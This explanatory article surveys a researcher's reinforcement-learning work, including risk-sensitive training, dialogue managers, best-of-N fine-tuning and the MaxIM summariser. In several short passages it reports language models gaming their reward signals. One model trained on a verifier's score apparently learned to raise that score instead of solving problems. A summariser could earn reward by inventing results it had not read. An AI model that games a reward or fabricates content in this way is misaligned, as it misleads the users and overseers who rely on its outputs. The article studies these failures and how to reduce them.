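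Larger batches do not help. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a share β > α of runs tie for the lowest score, the chance of escaping within n training steps is at most n·exp(−2N(β − α)²), where N is the number of runs in a batch. With 400 runs, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, the chance of escaping in a million steps is below one in ten million. The algorithms in Chow's thesis should be less vulnerable, because they also optimize the average cost, to which every run contributes.

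The remedy has two parts. The program starts by learning from all the runs and gradually narrows them to the worst share α over the first 80% of training. Meanwhile, it learns which conditions lead to bad results and produces them more often, for example by posting the guard on more runs. It gives these runs less weight to correct for their extra frequency. In the maze, the agent learned to take the long path only when the program used both parts. With gradual narrowing alone, the agent took the short path, and with harder conditions alone, the program remained as blind as before.

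The second test was a driving simulation with α = 0.01, in which a car follows an erratic driver who rarely brakes hard. The new method reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the alternatives. It learned to keep a safer distance and avoided the rare accidents that the risk-neutral policy had. Standard CVaR training did worse than the risk-neutral policy even on CVaR, the measure it was meant to improve. In the third test, assigning servers to user requests, standard CVaR training kept eight servers running at all times. The new method normally used five and added more when demand jumped, which gave a better CVaR and lowered average performance by less.

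The schedule for narrowing attention is a rule of thumb, and the authors do not claim that it is the best. The method also requires some control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator and often hard elsewhere. It deliberately exposes the agent to more danger during learning, and at first it does not train the agent to be especially careful. That is reasonable if crashes in training do no harm, but a robot learning among people would need the kind of protection that Chow's Lyapunov work was meant to provide.

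## How did his work turn to language models, and what has it found?

The recommender systems that Chow worked on with Boutilier would be more useful if they could hold a conversation, asking users what they want and explaining their suggestions. To do this, they would have to plan several replies ahead. Chow, Tulepbergenov and colleagues used reinforcement learning for this kind of planning in *A Mixture-of-Expert Approach to RL-based Dialogue Management*, which came out in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT.

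### Choosing among ready-made replies

They describe a conversation as an MDP. The state is everything said so far, the action is the program's next reply, and the reward measures the user's satisfaction. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰ replies of 20 words, most of them gibberish, and no program can try enough of them to learn which ones lead to good conversations.

A program can instead choose one word at a time, so that it never has more than 10,000 options. But five replies of 20 words then take 100 decisions, and the user's mood at the end gives little clue which words helped. According to Chow and colleagues, programs trained this way often plan badly and write incomprehensible sentences.

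Their own design separates the writing from the planning. A general language model is first trained on recorded conversations. The researchers then derive "experts" from it, each of which tends to produce one kind of reply, such as a question, an optimistic remark or a reply that matches the user's mood. At each turn every expert proposes a reply, and a manager picks one based on the conversation and the proposals. The paper uses nine experts plus the general model, so the manager has ten actions instead of 10⁸⁰. Only the manager needs to plan ahead, and because the experts already write fluent sentences, the researchers can focus the manager's reward on the user.

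The manager also has to learn without bothering real users. One version learned from recorded conversations and stayed close to the choices they supported. Another first built a model of how users reply, then practised talking with it.

In the test, the managers and several rival programs talked for up to five turns to DialoGPT, a language model that played the user. A classifier scored the simulated user's mood from −1 to 1. Among programs trained on Reddit conversations, the manager that had practised on a user model averaged 0.12, compared with −0.26 for ordinary word-by-word RL and 0.03 and 0.05 for the two better rivals. The manager's text was also more natural. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, was 83, compared with 169 for ordinary word-by-word RL.

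With 100 test conversations, the 0.07 lead over the best rival is probably not luck, but it is small on a scale from −1 to 1. A program can also make DialoGPT sound cheerful without satisfying a human user. The argument about the number of actions supports the design better than these scores do. A follow-up, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Expert Dialogue Management* (2023), kept the same division of labour and further studied learning from recorded conversations.

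### Films, tastes and pictures

Three papers that reached conferences in 2024 brought language models into recommendation. Recommender systems usually store each film and each user's taste as an embedding, a list of numbers that people can't interpret. In *Demystifying Embedding Spaces using Large Language Models*, Tennenholtz and colleagues fed embeddings into a language model so that people could ask about them, for instance to get a description of a user's taste. In *Factual and Personalized Recommendations using Language Models and Reinforcement Learning*, Jeong, Chow and colleagues (2023) trained a model to recommend films using a weighted sum of four rewards, for being factual, appealing, suited to the user, and relevant to what the user cares about. A classifier provides the factual reward by estimating whether the film's description supports the text. That reward alone would favour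 dull extracts from the description, while a reward for appeal alone could favour a misleading sales pitch, so the quality of the recommendations depends heavily on the weights. In *Embedding-Aligned Language Models*, Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues (2024) introduced EAGLE, an RL agent that steers a language model without changing it. The agent picks a series of instructions for revising a film plot, and earns its reward at the end if the plot's embedding lies in a region where no film exists but users would probably enjoy one.

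*Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) did something similar for pictures with an agent called PASTA. A user describes an image, then chooses among four sets of pictures in each of five turns. Before each turn, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes 25 more detailed versions of the description, and PASTA learns to select the four that will lead to the best final picture. When human raters compared the final pictures, PASTA had an 85% relative improvement over Gemini 1.5 Flash without the training, which does not mean it won 85% of the comparisons. With an image generator that PASTA had not trained on, the improvement was 20%. Training on simulated users alone gave slightly worse results than no training, but combining them with about 7,000 sessions with real people gave the best results.

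### Training a model for several tries

Developers often let a language model try a hard problem several times. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and a verifier, usually another model trained to predict which answers are right, picks one. Training normally ignores this and rewards each answer separately. In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, Chow and colleagues argue that a model that will be used this way should be trained for it.

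Suppose there are two problems. Model A solves the first with probability 0.5 and never solves the second. Model B solves each with probability 0.2. If a perfect verifier picks the answer, the models' average success rates are as follows.

| Tries | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

Ordinary training favors A. But A's extra tries mostly go to a problem it has already solved, so B overtakes it at three tries.

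The new objective is to choose the policy π, here the language model, that maximises

E[ R(x, y*) ], where y* is whichever of y₁, …, y_N has the highest verifier score r(x, y).

Here x is the problem, the N answers come from π, and R is the true reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Language models learn by gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the result. The training program uses these to adjust the parameters and improve the result. Keeping only the best answer makes gradients hard to use. If one answer scores 0.70 and another 0.69, a tiny change to either score usually leaves the same answer on top, but a large enough change abruptly switches the choice. The gradient of this choice is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the switch. Smooth substitutes exist, but they introduce errors and take much more computation.

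Chow and colleagues avoid the step by working with the probability that an answer comes out as the winner. They approximate it as

π_bon(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) · exp(λ_N · Q(x, y)),

where Q is the chance that y scores at least as well as another answer from the same model, and λ_N is a number that grows with N. A small change in the model now changes the winner's probability smoothly.

If answers are simply right or wrong and the verifier can tell, no approximation is necessary. A model that fails with probability p on one try fails N times with probability pᴺ. One version of the method learns only from correct winning answers, and gives each the weight

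N · pᴺ⁻¹ · (1 − p) / (1 − pᴺ).

With eight tries, a correct answer counts 0.03 if the model solves the problem half the time, and 0.40 if it solves it one time in five. Training therefore focuses on problems that the model sometimes solves but can't yet solve reliably. It doesn't help with a problem like A's second one, because the model never produces a correct answer to learn from.

The main experiments used Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. MATH is a collection of competition math problems, and HumanEval is a set of programming tasks. Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of N answers is right, which is what best-of-N would achieve with a perfect verifier.

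| Test | Before | After | How the model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, best-of-32 | 26.8% | 30.8% | A learned verifier picked the answer |
| MATH, pass@32 | 60.0% | 67.0% | The true reward picked the answer |
| HumanEval, pass@16 | 61.6% | 67.1% | Correct answers only, weighted by difficulty |

The three gains come from three versions of the method, so no single model had all of them. The version trained with the learned verifier hardly improved pass@N. Ordinary RL lowered pass@16 on HumanEval to 59.8% and slightly lowered pass@32 on MATH. This fits the example, because ordinary RL made the model better at what it could already do and left it with less variety.

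The first two rows also show how much a weak verifier lowers accuracy. Before training, the model found a right answer within 32 tries on 60% of the problems, but the verifier picked a right answer on only 26.8%. When Chow and colleagues made the answers more random, accuracy fell as the number of tries rose, because a larger batch contains more wrong answers and the verifier mistakes some of them for right ones. Accuracy held up better in a model trained with the verifier in place. Ordinary RL on the verifier's score did poorly, probably because the model learned to raise that score instead of solving the problem.

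Training the model for 32 tries also improved its accuracy on a single try, which rose from 22% to 26% with the learned verifier. The trained model did nearly as well with one answer as the original had with 32, which could lower computing costs. The gains carried over to two other sets of mathematics problems, and a 9-billion-parameter model showed similar trends. Chow and colleagues leave larger-scale tests to future work.

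Other groups pursued the same goal in 2025. Yunhao Tang and colleagues published a paper on training for inference-time objectives, and Christian Walder and Deep Karkhanis published one on training for pass@k. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) cites both.

Chow's credit on Gemma 3 does not show whether Google used the method in its own models, because the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* does not list him as a core contributor or describe what he did. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026) does not list him as a contributor.

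### A short memory for long texts

A language model that reads a long document or talks to someone for weeks can't process all the text at once. One remedy is to keep a running summary of fixed length. The model rewrites the summary after each new piece of text and can't return to the text itself, so it loses any detail the summary omits unless later text repeats it.

Jeong, Chow and three co-authors train such a summariser with a method called MaxIM. A separate model, which they leave unchanged, uses the summary to answer questions or talk to the user. A single score for that model's performance after 25 rewrites gives little idea of which rewrite lost the important fact, the same problem as with the 100 words of a conversation. MaxIM therefore uses reward shaping, adding two extra rewards at every rewrite.

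The first extra reward is for keeping what will matter later. During training, another model, the critic, knows the correct answer Y and calculates

log q(Y | summary) − log q(Y | no summary),

where q is the probability that the critic gives to the answer. If the summary raises this probability from 0.3 to 0.6, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. Subtracting the second term means that a question anyone could guess earns the summariser nothing.

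Jeong and colleagues justify this reward with a theorem that limits how much worse one can do with the summary than with the full history, based on how much information about Y the summary has lost. The limit is very loose. At the experiments' setting of γ = 0.9, it is about 141·R·√I, where R is the largest reward per step and I is the lost information. The two results can't differ by more than 20·R in any case, so the limit is only informative when I is below about 0.02 nats (0.03 bits). The theorem is a reason to try the reward, but whether it works has to be tested in the experiments.

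If the first reward is used alone, the summariser can earn it by making things up. Suppose it is reading a report on a drug trial and has not reached the results. If most published trials of this kind report a benefit, writing "the drug helped" makes the likely answer easier to predict, so the summariser is rewarded for stating something it has not read.

The second reward therefore ties the summary to its sources, which are the previous summary and the new text:

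log q(summary | sources) − log q(summary | no sources).

A claim gets no credit if it is no more probable with the sources than without them. Jeong and colleagues also considered testing whether the sources could be reconstructed from the summary, but rejected this because an invented sentence can be added to true ones without making the reconstruction harder. Their own test could still give some credit to an invented claim that suits the subject, since "The drug helped" is more probable after half a report on a drug trial than after no text.

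Both extra rewards have full weight early in training and then fade out, so the last part of training uses only the reward for the real task.

In the reading test, the summariser read 338 scientific papers in pieces of 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and kept a summary of at most 500 tokens. The second model then answered five multiple-choice questions per paper from the summary alone. It gained a point for a right answer, lost a third of a point for a wrong one, and could decline to answer.

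| Method | Score | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 31.3% | 68.1% |
| MemAgent, an earlier RL method | 52.9% | 46.0% |
| RL on the task reward alone | 54.4% | 43.7% |
| MaxIM | 66.4% | 32.0% |

These figures put wrong answers at between 1% and 2% of questions for both MaxIM and RL on the task reward alone. MaxIM did better because its summaries more often still contained the answer. The difference was larger for details from early in a paper, which had to survive 13 to 22 further rewrites, with MaxIM at 48.6% and RL on the task reward alone at 32.2%. Prompting alone needed a 2,000-token summary to reach 64.3%.

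The result depends heavily on when the extra rewards fade. Without fading, MaxIM scored 57.1%, less than three points above RL on the task reward alone. Fading them earlier or later than the best schedule gave about 61%. Both extra rewards were necessary, since the task reward plus the first one scored only 51.5%. Applying the method to a new task will probably require a search for a good schedule, and may yield less than the full 12-point gain.

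In the dialogue test, the summariser kept notes on what a simulated user wanted. With MaxIM, 4.3% of the claims in the final notes contradicted the conversation or had no basis in it, compared with 7.0% for RL on the task reward alone and 11.0% for prompting alone. MaxIM's notes also contained more supported claims, 40 on average against 23 and 19. Without the second extra reward, the share of bad claims rose to 6.5%, so that reward seems to reduce them in this test. The reading test showed no such benefit. Bad claims were rare for all the RL methods, and MaxIM had slightly more of them (1.1%) than RL on the task reward alone (0.7%).

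Better notes improved the conversations only slightly. An assistant with no notes, only the latest exchange, already scored 8.58 out of 10 for user satisfaction. MaxIM's notes raised that score by 0.05, while notes from RL on the task reward alone lowered it by 0.30, apparently because the assistant acted on false beliefs about the user. In conversations of ten turns or more, MaxIM's notes raised the assistant's score for keeping to the user's preferences by 0.30.

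Other methods scored higher than MaxIM in some comparisons. On scientific papers, a judge rated MemAgent's summaries more useful than those from prompting alone in 80.1% of cases, compared with 72.9% for MaxIM's. When the judge compared the two directly, however, it found MaxIM's summaries more useful at every stage of reading it checked. On dialogue, notes from RL on the task reward alone had a usefulness win rate of 79.8%, compared with 73.8% for MaxIM's.

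GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, judged all these comparisons, rated the dialogues and decided which claims had support. Jeong and colleagues chose a model from a different family than the Gemini models they were testing, which makes favouritism less likely, but no human raters checked its judgements in the main results. The multiple-choice scores are stronger evidence because each answer was either right or wrong.
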